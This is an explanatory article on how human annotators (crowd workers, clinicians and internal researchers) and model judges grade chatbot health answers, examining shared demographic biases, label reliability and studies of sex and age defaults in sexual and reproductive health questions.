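# Who should grade a chatbot's health answers? Crowd workers, clinicians, researchers and the biases they share with the model

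## What does it mean to have people grade a chatbot's health answers?

Medical chatbots answer health questions in ordinary prose. Most now run on a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. A few paragraphs of advice about contraception or chest pain have no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam, so researchers often ask people to read the advice and judge how good it is. These readers are called annotators, or "raters" in some papers, and each judgment they record is called a label. Studies often count these labels to measure how often a chatbot errs, or how much worse it serves one group of patients than another.

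Annotators bring their own knowledge and blind spots, which matter most when the study is about bias. Someone who assumes that only young women ask about birth control will see nothing wrong with an answer that suits only young women. If the chatbot's answers reflect the same belief, the annotator and the model have a shared assumption, meaning a belief about a demographic group that affects both the answers and the grades.

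### From question to label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which birth control is best for me?" The chatbot replies that the combined pill is a good choice for most women, that it is more than 99% effective if taken every day, that it often makes periods lighter, and that a doctor can prescribe it. A researcher puts the question and reply into an online form and sends it to an annotator. The annotator grades the reply by ticking a box, so the options on the form limit what the study can find.

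The simplest form of grading offers two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". An annotator could defend "correct" because every statement in the reply is true, or "incorrect" because the reply leaves out that doctors generally advise smokers over 35 against the combined pill. Unless the instructions specify whether a missing warning counts as an error, two careful annotators can choose different labels without disagreeing about any medical fact. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by having six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions separately for correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, each on a five-point scale.

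Results can also depend on whether annotators label a whole answer or each part of it. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators rate whole chatbot answers on a three-point scale and then label each section, roughly a paragraph or a list item. For short answers of one or two sections in which every section turned out to contain an error, the most common whole-answer rating was "fully accurate".

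Graders in a bias study may instead judge which people an answer is correct for. In *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions*, Levy, Sanchez Karver and colleagues (2024) showed annotators an answer beside a list of ten ages from 10 to 70, or of six US states, and asked them to tick each age or state for which the answer was correct. When the answer to a question depended on sex, annotators first decided whether the question concerned one sex or both, and then which sex or sexes the answer served. A question about pregnancy concerns women, but an answer that referred to "people with a uterus" earned ticks for both sexes, because a man reading it could tell that it did not apply to him. Birth control concerns both sexes, but the reply about the pill would get a tick only for women.

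A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance. For the birth control question, the criteria might be that the reply mentions smoking, names a method men can use, and warns that the pill does not protect against infections. The annotator marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the tally. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, uses up to 30 such decisions per answer. A rubric leaves less room for the annotator's taste, but it shifts much of the judgement to whoever wrote it. For example, if the rubric omits the criterion about men, a reply loses no points for failing to name a method they can use.

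In another form of grading, the pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better or less biased one. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) used this form in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* to compare Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, with its predecessor. On ordinary health questions, their physicians judged the newer model's answer less biased 2.9% of the time and the older model's 1.1% of the time. The rest were ties, which could mean either that both answers were fine or that both had the same fault.

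A counterfactual pair is two questions that differ in a single detail, such as "I am 24. Which birth control is best for me?" and "I am 44. Which birth control is best for me?" Pfohl's team designed a form for such pairs on which annotators judge whether the ideal answers should differ, then whether the actual answers do, and then whether the two answers together show bias. The last judgment depends almost entirely on the first. A 20-year age difference can change good advice about contraception, but a patient's race should not change an estimate of kidney function, though older formulas included it. An annotator who believes that race should change the estimate will mistake a biased difference between the answers for good medical advice.

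### Kinds of annotator

Members of the public are the closest stand-in for a chatbot's users. Pfohl's team recruited 262 of them through US survey panels, none with professional training in medicine or health equity. They can say whether a reply is clear, and a man of 50 can say that it seems meant for somebody else, but nobody should expect them to know which women ought to avoid the combined pill.

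A crowd worker is an annotator who takes paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Researchers who want medical knowledge at crowd prices can filter for people who list healthcare work in their profiles, referred to here as screened healthcare workers. Prolific states that participants report most filter answers themselves, and that the main exceptions are age and country of residence, which it verifies. Levy and her co-authors filtered for fluent English speakers in the United States who worked in healthcare and had an approval rating above 95%, and paid them $14 an hour. A filter on industry can admit a billing clerk as well as a midwife, and it doesn't check what they know about contraception.

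A verified clinician is one whose qualification somebody has checked. Prolific sells access to such people separately. Its help page, *Domain Experts*, describes skills tests and checks of credentials and work experience, and a sales page on healthcare evaluation adds that the company looks clinicians up in professional registers such as that of Britain's General Medical Council. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but verified clinicians do cost more. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners from this pool $130 an hour. A licence also covers many specialties. The physicians Bologna and colleagues hired on another platform came from general medicine, internal medicine, pathology, radiology and surgery, and a radiologist may not have prescribed a contraceptive for years.

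Health equity experts study why some groups have worse health or get worse care than others. Some of the nine in the Google study came from social work or epidemiology, and five also had medical training. Equity experts are well placed to judge whether an answer repeats a stereotype or ignores the cost of a treatment, but perhaps not whether it gives the right dose. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may lean towards biological explanations, equity experts towards social and historical ones, and the public towards their own experience. They offer this as a possible reason for the groups' different ratings but did not test it.

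The last kind of grader is the internal annotator, who belongs to the research team or works for it. In Levy's study, the two researchers who labelled answers by age and state had reference pages on current law in the six states covered. The first readers in Cecil and Freedman's study were employees and collaborators: six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals. The kinds of grader overlap, since a doctor on the project's payroll is both a clinician and an internal annotator. Unlike other graders, internal annotators usually know what the study is looking for, which helps them apply the instructions but can also bias their labels.

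### Bias audits and the missing detail

A bias audit tests whether a model serves some demographic groups worse than others. The faults it looks for can be ordinary. Pfohl's team gave its annotators examples that included an answer about joint health which states that young people are not at risk, and an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth.

Underspecified questions, such as "Which birth control is best for me?", are useful in an audit because the right answer depends on facts about the asker that the question leaves out. A good reply can cover the main cases or ask for the missing facts. If a reply does neither, the kind of person it fits is the model's default. If the user had typed "I am a 45-year-old man", the default would have stayed hidden because the model would already have had those facts.

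For their audit, Levy and colleagues collected 187 questions about sexual and reproductive health from two public advice sites. The answer to each question depended on age, sex or location. They asked the model each question without personal details, then again with a line such as "I am a female" or "I am 40 years old", and measured by computer which of the second set of answers was most similar to the first answer. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, the answer without personal details was closest to the answer for a woman on 61% of the questions that depended on sex.

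An answer can read like the one for women and still be correct for men, so the study also needed people to judge correctness. Their labels put GPT-3.5's bare answers at 98% correct for women and 84% correct for men. The measured bias is this 14-point gap, which comes entirely from the annotators' labels. An annotator who shares the model's default may well label the same answers differently from one who does not.

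### Reliability, validity and the reference label

Labels are reliable when annotators who read the same answer give it the same label, and valid when that label is correct. Studies can measure reliability by having several people label the same items and computing inter-annotator agreement, often corrected for matches expected by chance. Validity is harder to measure because it requires an independent way of knowing the correct label.

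In one case from the Google study, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the old misconception that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Five physicians and five health equity experts checked the answer for bias, and only one person in each group flagged it. A majority vote in either group would have wrongly labeled the answer free of bias. Pfohl and colleagues caught the error only because they later compared the answers with earlier work on race-based myths in medicine. They list the lack of a "ground truth" for their ratings among the study's limitations.

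To score anything, most studies still have to treat some label, called the reference label, as correct. It may be a majority vote, one doctor's opinion, or the result of adjudication, a second review that settles conflicts between earlier labels. Whichever a study uses, the label comes from people who could have been wrong.

Reference labels that miss errors can distort an annotator's scores. Suppose 100 sentences of chatbot advice contain 10 real errors, and an annotator reports 8 errors, 6 of them real. Her recall, the share of real errors that she found, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Her precision, the share of her reports that are real errors, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Now suppose the people who made the reference labels noticed only 3 of the 10 errors, and she found all 3. Measured against their labels, her recall is 3 out of 3, or 100%, and her precision is 3 out of 8, or 38%. The 4 real errors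 she missed no longer count against her, and 3 of the real errors she found are counted as false alarms.

Cecil and Freedman had a language model, GPT-5, look for factual errors in sections of chatbot answers that people had already labelled. Their first reference set held only the 1,339 sections on which all the first readers agreed, and just six of those were labelled as errors. The model found five of the six, a recall of 83%, but only 2% of the sections it flagged carried an error label, a precision of 2%. They then asked verified clinicians to adjudicate the disputed sections, including those that only the model had flagged, and added the verdicts to the reference set. Against this larger set, the same model output had 90% precision and 71% recall.

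The 90% figure is probably somewhat too favorable to the model, because its flags helped determine which sections the clinicians saw, and the clinicians read its comments before giving a final verdict. Adjudication also left some uncertainty, since clinicians disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections that two of them reviewed. But these problems can't explain a rise as large as 2% to 90%, most of which comes from errors that the first readers had let through.

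### Why human labels still matter

Language models now do much of this grading. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, as GPT-5 did here. The use of model judges in health research has grown fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

Even when a model grades the answers, researchers usually check its grades against those of human experts, though sometimes only a few. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 13 involved no human experts, and the median among the other 36 was three. If three experts share a mistaken belief about older patients, a model judge that repeats it will pass the check. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of medical second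 opinions from language models, keeps physicians as the main reference and recommends checking a model judge against them separately for each criterion, because it may agree with them on one criterion but not another.

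## What happened when healthcare workers on a crowd platform shared the models' assumptions?

While auditing chatbots for bias, Levy and colleagues found that screened healthcare workers they had hired as annotators on Prolific held the same biases as the chatbots. The team kept such workers for the questions about sex, with a filter meant to discard biased labels, and gave the questions about age to two of its own researchers. *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Sexual and Reproductive Health Questions* (Levy, Karver and colleagues, 2024) covers this in only a few sentences, both in the March preprint and in the November version. Those sentences leave a lot out, but readers can check some of it using the study's design and numbers.

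### The questions and the computer's comparison

The team chose its 187 questions from more than 1,000 on Planned Parenthood's blog and on Go Ask Alice, Columbia University's advice site, and called the set ContextSRH. Sex matters to 64 of the questions, age to 106 and location to 55, with some overlap. Researchers in public health and gender studies checked these assignments and advised on which groups to compare. The six states are the three most conservative (Wyoming, Idaho and South Dakota) and the three most liberal (Massachusetts, Vermont and Hawaii) in a ranking based on opinion surveys.

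The November version covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two models from Meta, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. Each model answered questions without personal details and gave another 1,518 answers to questions that named a group (106 × 10 for age, 55 × 6 for location and 64 × 2 for sex). The team also tried two Google models, which refused several questions, and published only computer comparisons for them.

For the computer comparison, the team used a program called SentenceBERT to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then scored how close each group's answer was to the bare answer, with 1 meaning that the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The team defined an unbiased model as one that covers all the relevant groups when a question names none, which means users who would rather not tell a chatbot their age or sex don't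 have to. With such a model, no group's answer would be closest to the bare answer more often than any other's.

By contrast, when no age or sex was given, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to its answers for 18-year-olds (average similarity 0.92) than to those for 70-year-olds (0.82) or 10-year-olds (0.56). The answer for 18-year-olds was the closest of the ten on 20.7% of the questions, and the answer for 70-year-olds on 5.7%. The gap between the sexes was smaller, with 0.91 for women and 0.88 for men, and was not statistically significant for LLaMA-2.

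The team also needed people's labels because a similarity score cannot show whether a difference between answers matters to the person asking. For example, if someone says she is 10, the reply may differ from the one given without her age in tone as much as in medical content.

### How people labelled the answers

For the sex questions, Levy and colleagues hired five Prolific workers per model, so at most 15 people across the three models. They filtered for workers in either of two industry categories, "medical/healthcare" and "healthcare and social assistance". The second is broad enough to include social workers. The workers knew that an AI had written the answers.

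Each item opened with a relevance question (one sex or both?). The team used it to filter out inattentive workers and, explicitly, those who shared the models' bias, such as an annotator who believes that only women get yeast infections. If a worker passed, the team used that worker's label for the reply. A sex counted only if more than one of the remaining workers voted for it.

Two researchers did the labelling for age and location, and a group counted only if both had ticked it. The table gives the percentage of bare answers that counted as correct for selected groups. The figures for age come from the researchers' ticks, and those for sex come from the crowd workers' votes.

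| Group | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 10 | 53.8% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Age 25 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Age 40 | 95.3% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| Age 50 | 75.4% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Age 70 | 67.0% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Women | 98.4% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Men | 83.9% | 82.2% | 75.0% |

GPT-3.5 scored the same 97.2% at 21, 25 and 30. In whole answers, that is 103 out of 106, against 71 out of 106 at age 70. Most of the fall comes in a single step between 40 and 50, where 21 answers stop being correct. The gap between the sexes rests on far fewer answers. The percentages for GPT-3.5 fit 61 and 52 correct answers out of 62, so nine answers account for all of it. (The other two questions may have dropped out because the model declined to answer, or because too few workers passed the filter.)

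For age and sex, the labels and the similarity scores support the same conclusion, which the team takes as confirmation of the computer analysis. For location they match less well. Idaho's answer was the closest to GPT-3.5's bare answer on 23.6% of the questions and Wyoming's on 12.7%, yet the researchers found the bare answers correct for Idaho 64.8% of the time and for Wyoming 87.0%. An answer can resemble the one for Idaho and still get Idaho's law wrong, and only someone who knows the law or has looked it up would notice.

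### The assumption about pregnancy after 40

The team labelled the location questions itself because they require knowledge of current law. It took over the age questions because the crowd workers turned out to "contain the very biases we are examining in the models". The team's one example is that the workers did not associate pregnancy with people over 40.

It is not entirely clear how the team found this out. A caption describes the form for the age questions as part of the "Prolific survey", which suggests that crowd workers tried the age questions first and that the researchers disliked the results. But Levy and colleagues describe no such trial. They do not report how many workers took part, how many overlooked older mothers, or on which questions, so their statement could describe as few as two workers.

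The example itself is easier to check, because the United States counts its births. *Births*, the national report on birth certificates by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, shows that 4.2% of babies born in 2024 had a mother aged 40 or over and 3.8% had a mother under 20. *Effects of Age-specific Fertility Trends on Overall Fertility Trends* (Driscoll and Hamilton, 2025) shows that in 1990 teenagers had more than ten times as many babies as women of 40 and over (533,483 against 50,245). The older group did not overtake teenagers until 2023, when it had 147,054 births against 142,743. So an annotator who thinks of teenage pregnancy as an ordinary subject for a health question, and of pregnancy at 42 as a curiosity, has an outdated view of who gives birth.

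However, the next box on the form after 40 was 50, an age when births are much rarer. Osterman and colleagues report 12.7 births a year per 1,000 women aged 40 to 44, but 0.12 per 1,000 at ages 50 to 54. In all of 2024, 1,188 babies had a mother of 50 or older. An annotator who left 50 blank on a question about pregnancy might have been ignoring older mothers, or might have known the odds and thought them too small to count. Nobody can tell which without the workers' labels or the instructions they saw. It is fair to call an annotator biased for leaving out 40-year-olds, but much more debatable if the annotator ticked 40 and not 50.

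The team found that some people who say they work in healthcare hold this assumption, but these people were not necessarily doctors or nurses. Workers reported their own industry. Prolific hides a study's filters from participants, which makes it harder to lie to get into a particular study, but a billing clerk could have qualified by answering truthfully. The study did not test whether clinicians hold the assumption less often.

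### A filter that removes people for the trait under study

For the sex questions, the team used a relevance question to address shared assumptions. A worker who thinks yeast infections concern only women will probably see nothing missing from a reply about vaginal itching, and the relevance question catches this before the label counts. It adds one click per item, but it has weaknesses that affect the 98.4% and 83.9% figures.

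The filter discarded the most interesting result, the number of workers who failed the relevance question. Levy and colleagues do not report that number, which would have given a direct but rough estimate of how common the assumption is among people who work in healthcare. The estimate would have been rough because the same question served as the attention check, so workers who clicked "one" out of haste can't be told apart from those who believed it was the right answer.

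The filter also makes the surviving labels less independent of the researchers. The team decided in advance which questions concern both sexes, and anyone who disagreed lost their say on the answer. That is defensible for yeast infections, which men do get. It is less obviously right for pregnancy, which the instructions treat as relevant to women only, since a man may well ask how likely a condom is to fail. And passing the filter does not prove that a worker is free of the bias. Someone can know perfectly well that men get yeast infections, tick "both", and then read past the fact that every symptom in the reply is a woman's. (There are ways to build a filter that would catch this.)

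The voting rule, which requires more than one vote, also lets a minority decide, since two votes out of five are enough. The rule becomes stricter as fewer workers pass the filter. Suppose a reply covers only women's anatomy, and each worker has a 20% chance of wrongly marking it as correct for men too. The chance that at least two workers make this mistake is 26% with five workers, 10% with three, and 4% with two. Equally error-prone workers would therefore produce different scores for men depending on how many workers the filter had removed. The team doesn't report how many workers were left on each question or how often they agreed. Either figure would have helped readers interpret the gap between men and women for GPT-3.5, which was only nine answers.

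The evidence still supports a sex gap, though its size is uncertain. The gap appears in all three models, and for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 the similarity scores, which did not involve annotators, show a significant difference in the same direction.

### Two researchers and their instructions

The age labels do not depend on crowd workers, but they have their own problem. The instructions on the age form told readers to be "very liberal" and to consider rare cases, such as early puberty and pregnancy or birth control at older ages, so readers were warned about what the crowd workers had got wrong.

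If the crowd workers' form lacked that warning, then the team changed both the people and the instructions, and either change could explain any improvement. In that case, adding a sentence about older mothers might have fixed the crowd workers' labels with much less effort. If the workers saw the warning and ignored it, the evidence against them is much stronger. Levy and colleagues do not report whether the workers saw it, and they publish no crowd labels for age to compare with their own.

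Even with the warning, raters could reasonably disagree about how to fill in the form. One question asks about the chances of getting pregnant with a condom. The reply states that condoms are about 98% effective when used correctly, and it mentions breakage but not age. A lenient rater would count it as correct even for a woman of 50 and tick every box, since the advice holds for anyone who could conceive. A stricter rater would apply another of the form's examples, in which a reply that gives a single figure for the likelihood of pregnancy should get ticks only for the ages the figure fits.

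The researchers did disagree. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It treated every box as a separate yes-or-no decision, which affects the value. For location, kappa was 0.78 on GPT-3.5's answers, 0.64 on LLaMA-2's and 0.67 on LLaMA-3's. For age it was lower, at 0.37, 0.48 and 0.53 in the same order. (The preprint swaps the location values for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. One version must be wrong, but nothing else depends on which.) Levy and colleagues attribute the lower values for age to the large number of boxes and to age being continuous, which makes any cut-off between neighbouring ages a little arbitrary.

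That is a reasonable explanation, but the disagreement matters more than they suggest, because an answer counted as correct for an age only if both researchers ticked the box. GPT-3.5 had 1,060 boxes (106 questions and ten ages), and the published percentages imply that both researchers ticked 887 of them, leaving 173 that did not count as correct. The kappa of 0.37 implies that they agreed on about 88% of all the boxes, where chance alone would have given about 81%. So in roughly 125 of the 173 cases, one researcher thought the answer was correct for that age and the other did not. They agreed that it was wrong in only about 50.

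Some of the disagreements between the two researchers must have been about answers for older ages. Ages 50, 60 and 70 account for 94 of the 173 boxes, and even if every missing tick at the younger ages came from a disagreement, about half of the 94 would have to as well. If the team had counted a tick from either researcher, GPT-3.5's scores at those older ages would have been clearly higher and the age gap smaller. The 67.0% for 70-year-olds is better read as the share of answers both researchers accepted than as the share that was correct. The similarity scores, which don't depend on the ticks, still show a preference for young adults. But replacing the crowd workers did not settle what counts as a correct answer to an older person.

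The crowd workers' rule also favors "correct", while the researchers' rule favors "incorrect". When all five crowd workers voted, two lenient ones could get an answer marked correct for men, but one strict researcher out of two could get it marked incorrect for 70-year-olds. The 14-point gap between the sexes and the 30-point gap between ages 25 and 70 therefore can't be compared directly, and the study can't show that GPT-3.5 was more biased about age than about sex.

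### Newer models

Newer models have long since replaced all those in the study, so its percentages can't be assumed to describe today's chatbots. The team released its questions, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a rerun of ContextSRH on newer models. A rerun would need new location labels, because the original ones follow the law at the end of 2023.

The closest later work on defaults, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), used a different task. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 short patient cases in which sex should make no difference to the first diagnostic steps, left out the patient's sex, and made four models choose "male" or "female". At a middle setting for randomness, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini chose "female" 70% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case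 male. When the models could abstain, gpt-4o-mini always did and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases, which suggests that much of the labelling came from the forced choice. In a further test, though, the models listed five likely diagnoses for male and female versions of the same case, and the lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs. Some of that is random variation, since the lists overlapped less at higher randomness settings. These models are no longer new, but the results show that assumptions about sex did not end with GPT-3.5.

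More recent models do very well on accuracy. In July 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Two specialists with more than ten years' experience scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Median accuracy was 5.00 for two of the models and 4.88 for the third, and the specialists agreed closely. But none of the six scales measured whom an answer was for. One question was about how to recognize gonorrhea or chlamydia, whose symptoms differ between men and women. An answer that described only women's symptoms might have lost a point for completeness if the specialists noticed, but the score would not have shown that it left out men.

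## Do clinicians find more errors than crowd workers and other non-clinicians?

Clinicians tend to find more errors than lay people when the answers are short and the errors are obvious. For the long answers that chatbots usually write, there is less evidence, and some of it suggests the opposite. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, the medical professionals among the first readers found the smallest share of the errors. A team planning a bias audit may want to hire verified clinicians at nine times the price after reading about the crowd workers in the study by Levy and colleagues. The comparisons in this section can only show how much the extra money improves general accuracy, because none of them tested for shared assumptions about age, sex or race.

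### One nurse practitioner and a crowd

An early comparison, *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022), used chatbots much weaker than today's. The researchers collected 2,917 questions from Reddit, about half from a forum where people ask doctors for advice. They gathered replies from Reddit users, Amazon's Alexa and a research chatbot called DialoGPT. A nurse practitioner from Scotland's public health service graded how serious each question was and how far each reply went towards diagnosis or treatment. Mechanical Turk workers with good records graded a subset, with three workers grading each item.

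The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Individual workers matched the nurse fairly well on whether a question was medical (0.74), but poorly on how serious it was (0.42) and how risky the reply was (0.32). Combining the three workers' labels raised these figures to 0.86, 0.58 and 0.79.

Three workers together came close to matching the nurse's labels for the replies, but not for the seriousness of the questions, and Abercrombie and Rieser conclude that grading risk takes expertise. They may be right, but their reference label was one nurse's opinion, and some of the disagreements could be the nurse's mistakes. Few of the questions were serious, so the study also provides little evidence about the cases where a wrong grade would do most harm. Workers can also recognise that a reply recommends a treatment without knowing whether the treatment works.

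### Errors planted on purpose

In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing who finds errors. They had GPT-3.5 write wrong answers to health questions and mixed these with sound ones, so the reference labels did not depend on anyone's judgement. Thirty Prolific members with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine and thirty with no such background judged 500 answers, with three people from each group reading each answer.

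One of the scores is the average of the share of faulty answers that a group flagged and the share of sound answers that it passed, so guessing earns about 50%. On questions from a health website, the graduates scored 84% and the lay people 75%. On questions about medicines, the scores were 73% and 61%. The third set held longer, messier questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and there the scores were 58% and 54%. Medical education helped in all three sets, but neither group did much better than guessing on the third.

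Some of the labels are debatable. When GPT-3.5 was asked what harm peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, it replied that the user should be careful because peroxide can cause damage. The study counts this as an error because it doesn't answer the question, but a reader looking for false statements could reasonably accept it. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83 between the graduates and the intended labels. That would require them to match on roughly nine answers in ten, but in the paper's results table the graduates are right on only 59% to 81%.

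Planted errors can also be cruder than the ones chatbots make by themselves. One of GPT-3.5's answers, for example, blames pneumonia mainly on cold weather and dairy products. The graduates said they relied partly on their own knowledge and partly on sites such as the NHS's and BMJ Best Practice, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing where to look.

### Long answers with real errors

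Cecil and Freedman built their dataset, MDHJudgments, from 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The answers had eight sections on average. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 with instructions to include a factual error.

After the first readers and GPT-5 had gone through the answers, 834 sections went to adjudication:

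- 402 on which the first readers disagreed with one another
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 from answers with a planted error that everyone had missed
- 8 that the first readers had flagged and GPT-5 had not

Twenty-one verified clinicians from Prolific's pool of general practitioners judged these sections. So did 156 fact-checkers, whom Prolific had tested on finding inaccuracies and citing valid sources. The two groups worked separately, so the first readers can be scored against either group's judgments.

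| First readers | Sections read | Recall, clinicians' verdicts | Precision, clinicians' verdicts | Recall, fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision, fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 AI researchers | 744 | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| 6 students in medical training | 1,695 | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
| 8 medical professionals | 1,514 | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |

The medical professionals missed about seven in eight errors and had the lowest precision of the groups. Reluctance to call something an error doesn't by itself explain the misses, because readers who flag only the clearest cases should have higher precision than the others. The groups rank in the same order on recall whether clinicians or fact-checkers supply the reference labels.

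The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for every answer they read, while the medical professionals could rely on memory, so the comparison doesn't show that AI researchers know more about cystic fibrosis than doctors do. An AI researcher who opens a hospital's page on cystic fibrosis may notice a wrong dose that a doctor misses. In *MedHalu*, people with medical degrees did better than lay people, and at least some of them looked things up.

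The groups also read different sections, which weren't randomly assigned. If the AI researchers got answers with more obvious errors, that alone would raise their recall. The groups were small too, so one diligent AI researcher could have raised the recall figure for all six. The published margins of error (29% to 44% for the AI researchers, 9% to 14% for the medical professionals) don't account for such differences between individuals, because Cecil and Freedman calculated them by resampling answers, not people.

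Some of the errors could be found without medical knowledge. First readers were told that they did not need to check references, but many did. The adjudicating clinicians classed 29% of the AI researchers' comments as about citations, compared with 21% of the medical professionals'. AI researchers may look for invented references first because they know that language models produce them.

All three groups did badly, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. First readers found, on average, 21% of the errors identified by the clinicians' verdicts. Having several people read each answer helps only if the study combines their labels in the right way. If three readers each find 21% of the errors independently, together they will find 51%, but a majority vote will keep only 11%, fewer than one reader finds alone. Voting helped the Mechanical Turk workers because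 they had to grade every item, and their mistakes partly cancelled out.

### What the comments did to the clinicians' verdicts

The clinicians who adjudicated first judged a section from their own knowledge. In 35% of these judgments they found a major error, in 30% a minor error, and in 22% no error. In the other 12% they said they would need to do research. They then read comments from the earlier readers and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them.

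After reading the comments, the clinicians changed a fifth of all their judgments to "error". They did so in nearly every case in which they had wanted to do research and in about a third of those in which they had seen nothing wrong. One section listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis together as causes of greasy stools. A clinician found no error in it at first. After reading GPT-5's objection that ulcerative colitis usually does not cause greasy stools, the clinician wrote, "I was initially wrong", and recalled that the disease sits too far down the gut to affect fat absorption.

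Other changes may be less sound. Only clinicians who had not already reported an error were asked to judge the section again "assuming the comments are correct", so a clinician who had no idea whether a comment was true could still properly answer that the section contained an error. Clinicians could revise their earlier answers, but this question could only add errors to the reference set. Some errors that first readers "missed" may therefore be mistakes in the comments, which would make everybody's recall look worse than it was.

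The fact-checkers' verdicts are a useful check because the fact-checkers had to look for evidence. Unlike the first readers' scores, their verdicts also allow a comparison of clinicians and non-clinicians on identical sections. On first reading, the fact-checkers reported an error in 47% of their judgments and wanted to do research in 35%, compared with 65% and 12% for the clinicians. By the end, the clinicians had found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. These totals leave out sections on which two members of the same group disagreed. Medical training clearly made people more willing to judge without looking anything up, but it is harder to tell whether it made them more accurate, since no third party knew the right answers.

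Individual cases suggest that each group had its own weakness. One chatbot answer stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can leave teenagers with lasting fatigue. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major hospitals and called it a fabrication, while a clinician accepted it as a possible complication. In another case, both agreed that a section about diet in cystic fibrosis was wrong, but they disagreed about how many calories patients need. The fact-checker cited a children's hospital that says teenagers need 30% to 50% more than usual, while the clinician wrote that many children need two or three times the usual amount.

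### Errors in a dataset that experts had already labelled

GPT-5 found far more errors than the average first reader. Its recall was 71% against the clinicians' verdicts and 80% against the fact-checkers'. To see how much GPT-5 had gained from helping to choose the sections, Cecil and Freedman ran it again and scored the new output, whose flags nobody had adjudicated. Recall fell only to 67% and 74%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not helped choose the sections, reached 59% and 65%.

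They then tried the method on MedExpert, a 2025 collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Experts had already marked the errors in these answers, usually with one expert per answer. Verified clinicians reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the experts had not, and agreed that 51 (78%) contained errors. They also reviewed 59 sections that the experts had flagged and GPT-5 had not, and agreed that only 32 (54%) did. In this sample of disagreements, the practising clinicians sided with GPT-5 more often than with the earlier experts.

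The clinicians saw only disputed sections and used a broader definition of error than the original experts had, so the 78% doesn't mean that MedExpert's labels are mostly wrong. Some of the upheld errors hardly matter, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Another, about how much bleeding is normal after the same test, could harm a patient who believed it. Experts evidently leave some serious errors unmarked in a single reading, but nobody can tell how many from a sample of disputed sections.

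### Lenient lay people and inconsistent doctors

Other recent studies asked people to score answers rather than find particular errors, and lay readers often gave higher scores than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts in communication. The workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Their agreement with the experts was also low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Judging empathy is more subjective than checking a drug dose, so this result may not carry over to accuracy.

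In *But it sounded confident*, 115 lay participants judged chatbot advice about common complaints. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% recognized accurate advice as accurate. They were less sure about inaccurate advice. On one inaccurate answer about chest pain, 42% called it inaccurate, 27% called it accurate and the rest were neutral. More of them, 76.5%, rejected another inaccurate answer, but annotators like these would still let many errors through.

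Lay people's trust is also an unreliable substitute for a clinician's judgment of accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated the same answers from three chatbots. Lay people put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With ChatGPT, lay people had more trouble understanding the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a lay rating partly measures how easy an answer is to read.

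Clinicians also differ from one another, so a chatbot's measured error rate can depend on which clinician grades it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians checked ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had asked about medicines. A doctor with one year's experience found factual errors in 46% of the answers, one with four years' experience in 33%, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience in 56%. The pharmacologist may have caught more real errors or may just have been stricter, and the study had no reference label to show which.

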